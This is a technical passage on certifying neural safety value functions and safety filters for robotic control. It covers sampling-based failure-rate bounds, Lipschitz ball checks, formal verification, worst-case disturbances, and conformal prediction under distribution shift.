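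Even a violation rate of exactly zero would leave room for failures. Suppose the Dubins car points straight at the centre of the disc, and its network is perfectly symmetric there. The derivative that decides between left and right is zero, and a controller programmed with a sign function then doesn't steer. The car drives through the disc. These head-on states form a surface with no volume, so uniform sampling will never find one. (The worked numbers and examples in this section are illustrative calculations unless a source is named.)

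### Small volumes and repeated starts

When a system has many state variables, a region with a small share of the volume can span much of each axis. Suppose $S$ is a nine-dimensional box, and every rollout that starts in a smaller box inside it fails. If the smaller box spans 36% of each axis, it fills $0.36^9$ of the volume, or about one part in 10,000. A certificate at ε = $10^{-4}$ therefore permits a connected region of failures that covers more than a third of the range of every position and about 130 degrees of every car's heading. A box with the same share of the volume spans 4.6% of each axis in three dimensions, 49% in thirteen and 83% in fifty.

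Plots can easily miss such a region. A slice through two of the nine variables shows the failing box only if the other seven are all fixed at values inside it, in which case the box covers 13% of the plot. Clustered failures are realistic, since the errors of Lin and Bansal's undertrained car network were concentrated around one heading.

The rate also adds up over repeated use. If a fleet makes $n$ independent starts from the certification distribution, the chance of at least one failure can be as high as

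$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

At ε = $10^{-4}$, the chance of at least one failure is 1% in a hundred starts, 9.5% in a thousand and 63% in ten thousand. An operator who wants at most a 1% chance of any failure in ten thousand starts needs an ε of about $10^{-6}$, which takes about a hundred times as many rollouts to certify.

The chance of at least one failure over many flights depends on whether the starting states are drawn independently. Suppose someone draws one launch site at random and a drone then starts there, in the same state, ten thousand times. The chance of any failure is at most one in 10,000, but if the site is bad, every flight fails. The expected number of failures is the same as if each starting state were drawn independently.

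### From sampled states to their neighbours

A successful rollout proves that its starting state is safe. To prove that every state is safe, an engineer also needs a fact that connects each sampled state to the states around it. This is usually a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a function can change as its input changes.

The Dubins car has a simple limit of this kind. Start the car from two nearby states and apply the same steering signal to both. The two paths have the same shape, but one is shifted and turned relative to the other. At speed $v$ and over a horizon $T$, the smallest margins along them satisfy

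$$|J_u(x)-J_u(x')|\;\le\;|p-p'|+vT\,|\theta-\theta'|,$$

where $p$ is the position and $\theta$ the heading. For a two-second horizon, $vT$ is 1.2 metres. If a rollout clears the disc by 10 centimetres, then replaying its steering also works from every start for which the right-hand side is below 10 centimetres. The engineer has to replay the recorded steering because the induced controller might turn the other way from a neighbouring state. The argument therefore proves that $V$ is positive at the neighbours, but it doesn't prove that the induced controller succeeds there.

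She can cover a square two metres wide and all headings with a grid of 22 starting positions along each side and 114 headings, which takes about 55,000 rollouts. Each rollout that clears the disc by at least 10 centimetres certifies its whole grid cell, with no ε or β. Cells whose rollouts clear it by less remain uncertified. Certifying cells with a clearance of only one centimetre takes about 51 million rollouts.

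Three cars require far more rollouts. The distance between two cars can change by the sum of their shifts, so each car may shift by only 5 centimetres. That takes about 420,000 starts per car and $7\times10^{16}$ combinations. A computer that simulated a million rollouts a second would need more than two thousand years to run them all. Halving the clearance multiplies the number of starts by $2^n$ in $n$ dimensions, which is 8 for one car and 512 for three.

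Random sampling does not avoid the need for so many rollouts, although smoothness lets a rate certificate exclude some individual failures. If $V(x)\le0$ at some state of the single car, then $V$ is below 11.3 centimetres at every state within 11.3 centimetres of it, measured as above. These neighbours fill slightly more than $10^{-4}$ of the car's state space. The engineer can therefore count a rollout as failed whenever the car comes within 11.3 centimetres of the disc, and certify $S$ at ε = $10^{-4}$ on that stricter test. With probability at least $1-\beta$, no state in $S$ is then truly unsafe, except perhaps near the edge of $S$, where part of the neighbourhood lies outside. For three cars and a 10-centimetre allowance, the neighbourhood fills only $6.5\times10^{-16}$ of the space. Certifying a rate that low at β = $10^{-16}$ takes about $6\times10^{16}$ rollouts, nearly as many as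 the grid.

### Certifying a ball of states

In *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2024) certify small balls of states in 10- and 12-dimensional systems. The vehicles in these systems must reach a target without violating any constraint, despite any disturbance of limited size.

The method first simulates the learned policy from the centre of the ball without any disturbance, and records the control inputs. It then bounds how far any other trajectory under the same inputs can stray. If the ball has radius $\rho$, the disturbance never exceeds $\bar d$, and the dynamics have Lipschitz constants $L_x$ in the state and $L_d$ in the disturbance, then the distance after $t$ steps is at most

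$$\Delta_t = L_x^t\,\rho+\sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1}L_x^\tau L_d\,\bar d.$$

The first term is the initial difference, magnified at every step, and the second is the sum of the magnified disturbances. If the recorded trajectory reaches the target with a large enough margin to allow for $\Delta_t$, and stays far enough from every constraint until then, the recorded inputs work for every state in the ball. The proof doesn't use the learned value, so a poor network can only reduce the number of balls that pass.

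The bound grows quickly. For motion along one axis with a time step of a tenth of a second, a ball of radius 0.1 grows to 0.21 in 15 steps, and an unpredictable acceleration of 0.1 metres per second squared adds about as much again. Li and colleagues therefore offer a second, slower test that can certify balls the first one rejects. It searches a convex set that contains every trajectory the system could follow, and finds the one that comes closest to breaking each requirement. This search is a second-order cone program, a type of optimization problem that standard software solves reliably.

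In their 12-dimensional example, one small drone races another and must overtake it on the way through a gate, while the other drone's acceleration varies unpredictably by up to 0.1 metres per second squared. Simulated runs succeeded 88.9% of the time from random states in the set that the network classed as safe, and 100% of the time from states that the cone program had certified. In a 10-dimensional problem where a car overtakes on a highway, the figures were 99.2% and 100%.

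The drones also flew the race from 50 certified starts. A few flights crashed, and Li and colleagues excluded those because the battery was low or the motion-tracking cameras had failed. They report that the overtaking drone succeeded from all 50 starts when neither problem occurred. The proof doesn't cover low batteries or camera failures, so the crashes don't contradict it, but someone flying the drone would still count them as failures.

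Li and colleagues note that the work for one ball grows only polynomially with the dimension. The number of balls needed to cover the space still grows exponentially. A 12-dimensional ball of radius 0.1 has a volume of $1.3\times10^{-12}$, so covering a box one unit wide along each axis takes at least 750 billion balls. Li and colleagues estimated the volume of their certified sets from 10,000 random states instead of covering the space.

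The method is more practical during operation, when only the ball around the current state matters. Both tests ran at about ten checks per second. Because each check covers a ball, it doesn't require an exact estimate of the drone's state.

### Checking one step everywhere

A proof can also avoid reasoning about long trajectories. Suppose every state in a set satisfies the safety constraint, and from each of these states some control keeps the next state in the set. By induction, a system that starts in the set can stay safe forever. Both conditions involve at most one step, so a solver can try to verify them for all states in the set at once.

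*Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses mixed-integer linear programming to check every state. A network with piecewise-linear units divides the state space into regions where its output is linear, and the solver searches all of them for a counterexample. If it finds one, training continues on that state and the solver searches again.

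The computation required typically grows exponentially with the dimension here too. Yang and colleagues report that verifying a fairly small network for a four-dimensional system can take more than two hours. In high dimensions, counterexamples become so sparse that they are hard to find, yet a single one makes the proof fail. Training on counterexamples also tends to shrink the safe set, and in some of their experiments the set vanished. They added techniques to address all three problems and obtained verified networks for all nine control tasks in their benchmark. They assume deterministic dynamics with no disturbance.

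*ConDR* applies the same idea in continuous time and allows for an opponent. Let $d$ be the disturbance. A smooth function $\tilde V$ is called a subsolution of the reachability equation if it equals $l$ or less at the final time, and if at every state and time

$$\frac{\partial\tilde V}{\partial t}+\max_u\min_d\nabla\tilde V\cdot f(x,u,d)\ge0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tilde V(x,t)\le l(x).$$

The first inequality means that some control always keeps $\tilde V$ from falling, whatever the disturbance does. A system that starts with $\tilde V>0$ can keep it positive, and the second inequality then keeps the margin $l$ positive. So $\tilde V$ never exceeds the true value, and every state with $\tilde V>0$ is safe. As before, if the first inequality is violated by at most $b$, a threshold of $bT$ compensates for the violation.

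Givens and colleagues make the second inequality hold by construction, because their network can only subtract from $l$. They train the left side of the first inequality to be at least a small positive margin $\mu$, so that the inequality still holds when errors are smaller than $\mu$. They prove that the exact solution of this stricter problem lies below $V$ by at most $\mu$ times the remaining time. In a pursuit game where vehicles collide at a distance of 0.25, with a horizon of 1 and $\mu=0.02$, the difference is at most 0.02. A network could also satisfy both inequalities by classifying every state as unsafe, and theirs did so when trained without a further penalty.

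The learned values are much more conservative than DeepReach's. In two pursuit games with known solutions, the learned value was at or below the true value for 96% of states in three dimensions and 99% in six, compared with 66% and 47% for DeepReach. It missed 0.09% and 0.06% of the unsafe states, compared with 0.22% and 1.23% for DeepReach. In the three-dimensional game, four of the five networks that Givens and colleagues trained missed no unsafe states.

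They also used the networks as safety filters. For three cars that drove straight unless a filter intervened, collisions occurred in 4.2% of trials with the new network, 12.6% with DeepReach and 15.5% with no filter. Nobody had checked that the starting states were safe, so some of the collisions may have been unavoidable.

The guarantee covers every state only if the first inequality holds, or its violation has a known bound, at every state and time. Givens and colleagues found violations at 1% to 3% of their sampled points. A proof would need a Lipschitz constant for the inequality's whole left side, including the network's derivatives, and a covering of state space and time together, which adds one dimension. The solver that Yang and colleagues use would not apply directly, because ConDR's network uses sine units, which are not piecewise linear.

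### When something pushes back

Both of Lin and Bansal's papers assume that the system has no disturbances and leave worst-case disturbances to future work. Their certificates rely on the inequality $J\le V$, which no longer holds with a disturbance.

Let $V_R$ be the robust value, the largest margin that a controller can guarantee against every permitted disturbance. *Hamilton-Jacobi* methods compute it from the Isaacs equation, in which the controller maximizes and the disturbance minimizes. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) points out that this order lets the disturbance react to the control input at each time step. Now simulate a controller $\pi$ against one particular disturbance policy $\varphi$ and call the resulting margin $J_{\pi,\varphi}$. Two inequalities hold:

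$$\min_{\varphi'}J_{\pi,\varphi'}(x)\le V_R(x),\qquad \min_{\varphi'}J_{\pi,\varphi'}(x)\le J_{\pi,\varphi}(x).$$

The controller's worst-case value is a lower bound on the robust value $V_R$. The simulated value $J_{\pi,\varphi}$ is an upper bound on that worst-case value, so it may be larger than $V_R$. A successful rollout therefore doesn't prove that the state is robustly safe or that this controller can handle other disturbances.

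A one-dimensional system from Li and colleagues' paper shows how large the error can be. The state changes by

$$x_{t+1}=1.01\,x_t+0.01\,(u_t+d_t),$$

with $|u|\le1$ and $|d|\le0.5$. The controller must bring $x$ below −1 while keeping it above −2. Against the worst disturbance it succeeds only from starts below 0.5, because above that point the disturbance and the system's own growth together outweigh the control.

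Suppose an engineer instead simulates a random disturbance, drawn uniformly from −0.5 to 0.5 at each step. The disturbances nearly cancel out over time, and with full control almost every rollout from below 0.9 succeeds if it runs for long enough. She could certify the interval from −2 to 0.9 at a very small ε. But under a persistent disturbance the controller fails from every start above 0.5, and those starts make up 14% of her certified set.

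Simulating a cleverer opponent helps, but the result depends on which opponent is simulated. Givens and colleagues tested each filter from starting states known to be robustly safe, against a simple pursuer that always turns towards its target and a learned pursuer that follows a learned value function. In the six-dimensional game, with their own filter, 2.1% of trials ended in a collision against the simple pursuer and 7.8% against the learned one. A certificate based on the simple pursuer would therefore have understated the risk. The learned pursuer need not be the worst one either. Against DeepReach's filter in the three-dimensional game, it caused collisions in an average of 4.0% of trials and the simple pursuer in 4.6%, though the results varied widely between networks.

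The old argument would partly hold if the simulation used an optimal disturbance policy. No controller can achieve more than $V_R$ against such a policy, so success would prove that the starting state is robustly safe. It would not prove that the simulated controller is robustly safe from that state, because one of the controller's mistakes might lead to failure under a different disturbance. Finding an optimal disturbance policy is also as hard as finding $V_R$.

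Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, learn a disturbance policy alongside the controller. For each policy, they simulate one step with an input at its upper limit and one with it at its lower limit, then train the policy to imitate whichever gives the better next value for the controller or the disturbance, respectively. To compare methods, they still use Lin and Bansal's 2024 bound on the violation rate, with ε = 0.01 and β = $10^{-10}$. On a 13-dimensional quadrotor that must fly through a gate, their method certified 3.65% of the state space, while the two other methods certified none. Failure is unavoidable from most random starting states here because the quadrotor is about to exceed a speed limit.

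In the other certified example, two cars pass each other beside a stranded vehicle. The certificate covered the whole region of starting states in ordinary traffic, although 286 of 100,000 rollouts from that region failed. Even if every rollout includes the learned disturbance policy, the bound limits failures only against that policy.

An engineer can get a valid rate for worst-case disturbances by changing the test that she applies to each sampled state. Instead of running one rollout, she can run Li and colleagues' check, which allows for every disturbance up to the stated size, and count the states that don't pass. A state that passes is robustly safe, so

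$$\Pr\big(V_R(x)\le0\big)\le\Pr\big(x\text{ does not pass}\big),$$

and the Clopper-Pearson bound limits the right-hand side. She doesn't need to cover the state space, and she can shrink each ball to a single point, which removes the first term of $\Delta_t$. (The combination is an observation made here, though Li and colleagues' volume estimates already sample states in this way.) The main drawback is that the recorded inputs cannot react to the disturbance. Many states that a reacting controller could save will therefore not pass, and over a long horizon perhaps none will.

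### What each kind of guarantee is good for

Sampling has mostly practical advantages. It needs only a simulator, works with any network or controller, and takes the same number of rollouts in three dimensions as in thirteen. The deterministic methods need Lipschitz constants, bounds on the disturbance or a network that a solver can analyse. They also reject states that are safe but hard to prove safe. With a week of computing time, an engineer can certify a useful safety rate for a 13-dimensional quadrotor, but has little prospect of finding a proof that covers its whole safe set.

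But a failure rate is meaningful only if the starting state is random. An opponent who finds the failing box in the nine-dimensional example can force the system into it every time, however small the box is. Ordinary operation can have the same effect if the system's task keeps taking it to the same few states. Where a single failure would be intolerable, or where someone may be looking for one, the engineer needs the claim that every state is safe, at least for the states the system visits.

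For those states, local checks during operation are the most promising option so far. A rate computed beforehand can show that the controller is generally good, and a check like Li and colleagues' can then prove safety for the ball around the current state. If the check fails, the drone may still be safe, but this is unproven, so it must already have a fallback. It makes sense to look for that fallback while the last certified inputs still apply.

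## When deployment starts from different states

A certified failure rate applies to starting states drawn from the certification distribution, which is usually uniform over the candidate safe set $S$. Real trips rarely start that way. A delivery drone takes off from a few depots, and a car meets obstacles from some directions far more often than from others. Suppose that the system, the simulator and the induced controller stay the same and only the distribution of starting states changes, from $P$ during certification to $Q$ in use. Each starting state then succeeds or fails exactly as before, but the failing ones may come up more often. (The calculations in this section are made here unless a source is named.)

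### Three bounds on the new failure rate

Let $F$ be the set of states in $S$ whose rollouts fail. The certificate gives $P(F)\le\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\beta$. If $Q$ can be any distribution, $Q(F)$ can be as high as 1, because every trip might start in $F$. A useful bound on $Q(F)$ therefore needs a limit on how far $Q$ is from $P$.

One such limit is the total variation distance $d$, the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to the same set. Since $F$ is one of those sets,

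$$Q(F)\le\varepsilon+d.$$

With ε = $10^{-4}$, a distance of 0.01 allows a failure rate of 1.01%, about a hundred times the certified rate. The failure rate is this high if 99% of trips still start from states drawn from $P$ and the other 1% start in $F$.

The engineer may instead know that $Q$ is nowhere more than $M$ times as dense as $P$. Write $w(x)$ for the ratio of the two densities at $x$. Then

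$$Q(F)=\mathbb{E}_P\big[w(x)\,\mathbf 1\{x\in F\}\big]\le M\varepsilon,$$

where the indicator $\mathbf 1\{x\in F\}$ is 1 for a failing state and 0 otherwise.

If the ratio is very large in a few places but moderate on average, the chi-squared divergence $\chi^2=\mathbb{E}_P[w^2]-1$ may be a better measure. Applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality to the same expectation gives

$$Q(F)\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P[w^2]\;P(F)}\le\sqrt{\varepsilon\,(1+\chi^2)}.$$

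This bound is loose for small shifts. Even with no shift, it gives 1% when ε is $10^{-4}$. Applying the inequality to $w-1$ instead gives $\varepsilon+\sqrt{\chi^2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}$ for any ε up to one half, which equals ε when there is no shift.

The table compares the three bounds at ε = $10^{-4}$ for four shifts. The first shift uses the proportions of an example in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026). The next two assume that $S$ is a nine-dimensional box and that trips start uniformly in a smaller box inside it.

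| Change in the starting states | $d$ | $M$ | $\chi^2$ | $\varepsilon+d$ | $M\varepsilon$ | $\sqrt{\varepsilon(1+\chi^2)}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An extra 1% come from a region that fills 0.05% of $S$ | 0.01 | 21 | 0.2 | 1.01% | 0.21% | 1.10% |
| Each of the nine ranges shrinks by 10% | 0.61 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 61% | 0.026% | 1.6% |
| Each of the nine ranges halves | 0.998 | 512 | 511 | 99.8% | 5.1% | 23% |
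| 1% lie exactly on a surface inside $S$ | 0.01 | infinite | infinite | 1.01% | none | none |

The density ratio gives the best bound in the first three rows, and only the total variation distance gives any bound in the last. The table also shows that the number of state variables matters here, although it did not affect the number of rollouts, because the effects of narrowing each variable multiply together. Shrinking each range by 10% raises the density by a factor of 2.6 in nine dimensions and 194 in fifty.

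### Where a safety filter hands over control

A safety filter can produce starting states for which all three bounds are useless. In *When World Models Lie* (2026), Cao and Bansal describe a filter that switches from the ordinary controller to the safety controller when the learned value of the predicted next state falls to the threshold δ. If the safety controller is the induced controller, it starts from the state where the switch happens.

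In continuous time, the handover states therefore all lie on the surface where $\tilde V=\delta$, which is the boundary of $S$. For a network built from sine functions, this surface has no volume unless the network's output is constant, so uniform sampling from $S$ has zero probability of drawing a handover state. The total variation distance between the uniform distribution on $S$ and the distribution of handover states is 1, and their density ratio is unbounded. Every handover could therefore end in a crash even if the certificate for $S$ holds, however small ε is. Handing over earlier, at a higher learned value, moves the surface into the interior of $S$, but the surface still has no volume.

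A digital controller checks the value at intervals, so its handovers happen in a thin layer just inside the boundary. If the Dubins car drives straight across a square two metres wide and checks a perfect value function every hundredth of a second, it travels 6 millimetres between checks. The tube is half a metre wide, measured across the car's path, so at each heading the states from which the next step enters the tube cover 0.003 square metres, or about 0.08% of $S$. A certificate at ε = $10^{-4}$ allows one in eight of those states to fail. With a check every millisecond, the layer is ten times thinner, and every state in it could fail under the same certificate.

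This problem doesn't arise with the exact value function. *One Filter to Deploy Them All* (2024), which describes a filter for a four-legged robot, cites a proof that the filter keeps the system safe against worst-case disturbances if the system starts outside the true tube. At the boundary, the filter picks the safe control closest to the ordinary controller's output instead of switching to full avoidance. Such a filter can keep the robot on or near the boundary for many steps, under a controller that wasn't tested during certification.

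None of these papers makes the zero-volume argument, but one research group recognizes in two papers that certifying a value function is not the same as certifying a filter. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) point out in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* that earlier fixed-threshold filters had no formal guarantees for the policy that results from switching. For the same reason, Tabbara and colleagues certify the complete filtered system in a separate stage.

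### Why failures may gather at the boundary

The certificate doesn't bound the failure rate near the boundary of $S$, which matters because failures are probably more common there. If the learned value is never wrong by more than some amount $e$, every truly unsafe state in $S$ has a learned value between δ and $e$. Deep inside the set, only a large error can make an unsafe state appear safe.

The choice of threshold adds to this. An engineer who wants a large set lowers δ until the failure rate reaches the limit, so she stops just as she starts to include many failing states. In Lin and Bansal's 2022 loop, the final threshold is the learned value of a rollout that failed, so at least one state on the boundary is known to fail. If its margin is strictly negative and the rollout changes smoothly with the starting state, nearby states on the boundary fail too.

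In the quadrotor test by Li, Verma and colleagues, 53% of the sampled starts closest to the network's boundary failed, compared with 4.1% of those deeper in the set, which is some evidence that failures cluster. The test used the network's uncorrected threshold, so a certified set should do better, but a filter that used the original boundary would have handed over control where failures were most common.

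The ordinary controller can make the problem worse because it may repeatedly steer the car towards danger along the same few routes. Where the network overestimates safety, the filter also intervenes too late, and the car may already be inside the true tube when the learned value reaches δ.

A raised threshold has the opposite effect. The undertrained Dubins network needed a threshold of 0.37 metres because of errors around one heading. At headings where the network was accurate, a filter with that threshold would hand over with more than a third of a metre to spare. The handover is therefore dangerous only where the network's error is about as large as the threshold, and the uniform certificate doesn't measure how often trips reach those states.

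### Sampling the states that occur in use

The most direct fix is to simulate trips with the ordinary controller, stop each at its first handover, and run the induced controller from there. If the trips are independent and each contributes one handover, the binomial test applies unchanged. At β = $10^{-3}$, the engineer needs 69,075 handovers without a failure to certify a failure rate of at most $10^{-4}$. If one trip in a hundred leads to a handover, collecting them takes about 6.9 million trips.

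This certificate covers only first handovers. After the induced controller has moved the car away from danger, the filter returns control to the ordinary controller, which may bring the car back to a different part of the boundary. Simulating whole filtered trips, as Tabbara and colleagues do in their second stage, avoids the problem because a trip counts as failed whichever handover went wrong. This gives a failure rate per trip, which is probably what the operator wants to know. However, if handovers are rare, the rate can be low even when the safety controller is dangerous. When one trip in a hundred has a handover, a rate of $10^{-4}$ per trip allows 1% of those trips to fail.

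A sample can easily miss the handovers even when it comes from realistic trips. To correct the learned value in their first stage, Tabbara and colleagues ran the filter with a threshold of zero and picked one state at random from each trip. In a trip of 200 steps with a single handover, the chance of picking the handover is 0.5%. With an error rate of 6%, as in their experiment, the correction could still be too small at every handover.

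Both kinds of simulation require a realistic distribution of trips and a fixed ordinary controller. A software update that changes how the drone approaches obstacles also changes where it hands over control, so the engineer has to run new simulations.

Certifying regions separately, as Lin and Bansal did with ten bins, makes the guarantee less dependent on the distribution of starting states. If the violation rate in every region is at most ε under that region's sampling distribution, it is also at most ε under any mixture of those distributions. The bound therefore holds even if every trip starts in one region, as long as starts within that region follow the distribution used for the test.

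For ordinary regions, separate certificates take more rollouts than a single stricter one. With ten regions of equal size, a target of $10^{-4}$ in each, and β = $10^{-3}$ divided among them, the zero-failure test takes about 921,000 rollouts in total. A single certificate for all of $S$ at $10^{-5}$ takes about 691,000, and it covers every $Q$ with a density ratio of up to 10, including those that spread all the starts evenly over one region. Separate certificates help when failures are concentrated in a few regions, which the engineer can then exclude.

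Drawing starts from a region itself helps far more when the region is very thin. In the car example, the layer holds 0.08% of the safe set. To certify it at $10^{-4}$ by sampling all of $S$, the engineer would have to show that the overall rate is at most $8\times10^{-8}$, which takes about 86 million rollouts. Drawing the starts from the layer takes 69,075. Finding these states takes little computation, because she can evaluate the network without simulating the states she rejects. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) already concentrates on the boundary when training filters. A test that did the same would still have to account for a density ratio, because an ordinary controller reaches some parts of the boundary more often than others.

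### Reweighting old rollouts

If the engineer knows the density ratio $w$, she can reuse rollouts from $P$ instead of running new ones. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) showed how to do this in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*. Covariate shift means that the input distribution changes while the relation between input and outcome stays the same. A deterministic simulator meets this condition because each starting state always gives the same rollout.

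Ordinary split conformal prediction gives each of the $N$ calibration scores the same weight. The weighted version gives score $i$ the weight

$$\frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}w(x_j)+w(x_{\text{new}})}$$

and puts the remaining weight, which belongs to the new point, at infinity. The threshold is the smallest value with a total weight of at least $1-\alpha$ at or below it. A score from a region that $Q$ visits twice as often as $P$ counts twice. If $w$ is correct, the new score falls at or below the threshold with probability at least $1-\alpha$, on average over calibration samples.

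Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise. They built prediction intervals that should contain 90% of new measurements and averaged the results over 5,000 random splits of the data. Ordinary intervals contained 90.2% of measurements from the original distribution, but only 82.2% after a shift towards certain operating conditions. Weighting with the true ratio raised the latter to 90.8%.

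The coverage varied more between splits than it had without a shift, because a few heavily weighted points counted for most of the total. Tibshirani and colleagues describe the loss with an effective sample size,

$$\hat N=\frac{\big(\sum_i w(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}\approx\frac{N}{1+\chi^2}.$$

When they ran the unweighted method on $\hat N$ unshifted points, its coverage varied by almost the same amount. For the car's handover layer, a million uniform rollouts have an effective sample size of about 800 if handovers are spread evenly over the layer. Even with no failures, a sample of that size supports a bound no better than 0.86% at β = $10^{-3}$. If the handovers lie exactly on the surface, the method doesn't apply, because the ratio $w$ doesn't exist.

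The formula is too optimistic about rare failures. In the first row of the earlier table, it gives an effective sample size of $N/1.2$ for $N$ rollouts. Suppose that 69,075 uniform rollouts produce no failures, which certifies a failure rate of at most $10^{-4}$ under $P$. All the remaining failures could be in the small region that $Q$ visits 21 times as often as $P$, so the failure rate under $Q$ could still be 0.21%. For bounding that rate, the effective sample size is only $N/21$.

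Pournaderi describes more precisely which factor applies. The guarantee of Tibshirani and colleagues is an average over calibration samples, whereas Pournaderi bounds the error rate for most individual calibration samples, as a certificate requires. The main term in this bound depends on the average weight over the share $\alpha$ of the new population where the weights are largest. In the example with a largest weight of 21 and an error rate of 5%, that average is 5.2, so the factor is much smaller than the largest weight suggests. This advantage disappears at the error rates in reachability certificates, because the most heavily weighted ten-thousandth of $Q$ lies entirely in the small region, where every weight is 21.

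Pournaderi also proves that every method of choosing a threshold incurs a loss governed by $1+\chi^2$ for some distribution of scores. Even for a modest target of 5% error with 95% confidence, and weights of up to 4, the new bound needs about 1,100 calibration points to give a useful threshold. A version based on Hoeffding's inequality needs 9,600. An older and cruder method, which Pournaderi attributes to Park and colleagues, divides the target error rate by $M$ and applies the Clopper-Pearson bound to the unweighted scores. It can give a threshold with as few as 239 points, but that threshold is usually far more conservative than necessary.

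Park and colleagues' main method keeps each calibration point with probability $w(x_i)/M$. The kept points are independent draws from $Q$, so the binomial test is exact again, but on average only $N/M$ points remain. Two engineers with the same data can also get different certificates, because the selection is random.

An engineer who can draw starting states from $Q$ and simulate them with little compute can run a new batch and needs none of these methods. Reweighting is useful when each outcome is expensive to obtain, as with real flights, or when the distribution of starting states changes too often to rerun the simulations each time.

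In practice she may have to estimate $w$. Tibshirani and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the new inputs from the old ones and used its odds as weights, which requires no outcomes from the new distribution. Logistic regression and random forests both gave an average coverage of 91.0%. In about 2% of cases, the random forest predicted a probability of 1, which made a weight infinite, so they limited its predictions. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) finds that estimated weights can even make the error rate vary less between large samples than the true weights do.

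These results concern error rates of 5% or 10%. Pournaderi cites a bound by Lei and Candès under which errors in the weights reduce average coverage by at most half the weights' mean absolute error. A mean absolute error of 0.0002 could therefore add $10^{-4}$ to the failure rate, which equals the certified rate. Estimating a density ratio that accurately in nine dimensions is unrealistic.

### Guarding against every nearby distribution

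When $Q$ is unknown, the engineer can ask for a certificate that holds for every distribution within a given distance of $P$. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes this approach for systems whose trajectories in use differ from those in the calibration data. It measures the distance with an f-divergence, such as total variation or chi-squared. The method finds the worst distribution within the permitted distance and chooses a threshold that works for it.

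*When Environments Shift* (2026) gives the worst-case coverage under total variation as $\max(0,\beta-r)$, where $\beta$ is the coverage under the original distribution and $r$ is the permitted distance. Coverage falls by at most $r$, which is the bound $\varepsilon+d$ again. To guarantee a failure rate of $10^{-4}$ in deployment, the engineer therefore needs $r$ below $10^{-4}$. If more than one start in 10,000 might come from a different distribution, no number of rollouts is enough.

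The first shift in the table shows how much the choice of distance matters. Its density ratio is 21, its chi-squared divergence is 0.2 and its total variation distance is 0.01. Suppose the engineer picks one of these measures and wants to guarantee a failure probability of at most $10^{-4}$ for every $Q$ at least as close to $P$, with β = $10^{-3}$. Limiting the density ratio requires about 1.45 million rollouts without a failure. Limiting the chi-squared divergence requires about 138 million, because she has to certify a failure probability of at most $5\times10^{-8}$ under $P$. If she limits only the total variation distance, no number of rollouts is enough. The chi-squared limit requires so many more rollouts than the density ratio limit because it also allows distributions that visit a very small failing region thousands of times as often as $P$.

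*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) notes a similar restriction. Its correction works only for certain combinations of sample size, failure probability and shift.

The engineer can sometimes use a smaller distance by comparing outcomes instead of starting states. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024) places its limit on the distribution of prediction errors. Two distributions of starts can be far apart and still produce similar margins, for example if a drone moves from one open field to another. The distance between the margins is never greater than the distance between the starts. But she needs rollouts from $Q$ to measure the distance between the margins, and she could use those rollouts to count failures directly. In all these methods the distance is an assumption,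 and the certificate is false if the assumption is too optimistic.

### Correcting the filter during operation

Adaptive conformal inference assumes nothing about $Q$. It adjusts the threshold after every prediction. Let $\alpha$ be the target error rate and $\alpha_t$ the rate used to set the threshold at step $t$. If the new score exceeds the threshold, $\text{err}_t$ is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The update is

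$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\lambda(\alpha-\text{err}_t),$$

where $\lambda$ controls the speed of adjustment. An error lowers $\alpha_t$ and makes the next prediction more cautious.

The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. When $\alpha_t$ drops to zero or below, the method uses an infinite threshold, so no error can occur and $\alpha_t$ rises again. When it reaches 1, an error is certain and it falls. It therefore always stays between $-\lambda$ and $1+\lambda$, which limits how far the number of errors can drift from its target. Starting from $\alpha_1=\alpha$,

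$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max\{\alpha,1-\alpha\}+\lambda}{T\lambda}.$$

This bound holds for any sequence of states, even one chosen by an opponent, but it is weak for a single trip. With $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ both 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.1 after 200 steps, so up to 15% of the predictions may be wrong. Reducing it to $10^{-4}$ takes 200,000 steps.

Huriot and colleagues use this method to decide when a filter should hand over control to a safety controller. After each step, the filter compares the learned value of the chosen action with an updated value calculated from the next observation, and it hands over earlier if the first value has been too high. In two simulated navigation tasks, this filter had fewer safety violations than one with a fixed threshold. Huriot and colleagues call the guarantee soft, and they don't certify that the safety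 controller works once it has taken over. Cao and Bansal object that the updated value also comes from the learned value function, so the network's estimate of the danger can be wrong without producing any error for the filter to correct.

Cao and Bansal instead compare the predicted next state with the one inferred from the robot's sensors, mainly to detect errors in a learned model of the dynamics. They draw a ball around each new prediction, with a radius based on recent errors, and use the lowest learned value in the ball to decide whether to hand over control. They cap the radius at a limit calculated from earlier trips, which keeps the filter from becoming too cautious. At the start of a trip, when there are few recent errors, the filter uses the largest permitted radius. Similarly, after its first step, Huriot and colleagues' filter hands over control until it has enough scores to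 calculate a finite threshold.

The limit on the radius again depends on an assumption about the distribution. Cao and Bansal's bound for a single trip requires the new trip to be exchangeable with the earlier ones, which is no longer true if trips start from different states. When the assumption holds, setting each of the three error levels and $\lambda$ to 0.05 guarantees with probability at least 95% that the prediction error exceeds the radius in at most 20% of a trip's steps. For a trip of 200 steps, that allows 40 bad predictions, which may all come just before a handover.

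## When the real system differs from the simulated one

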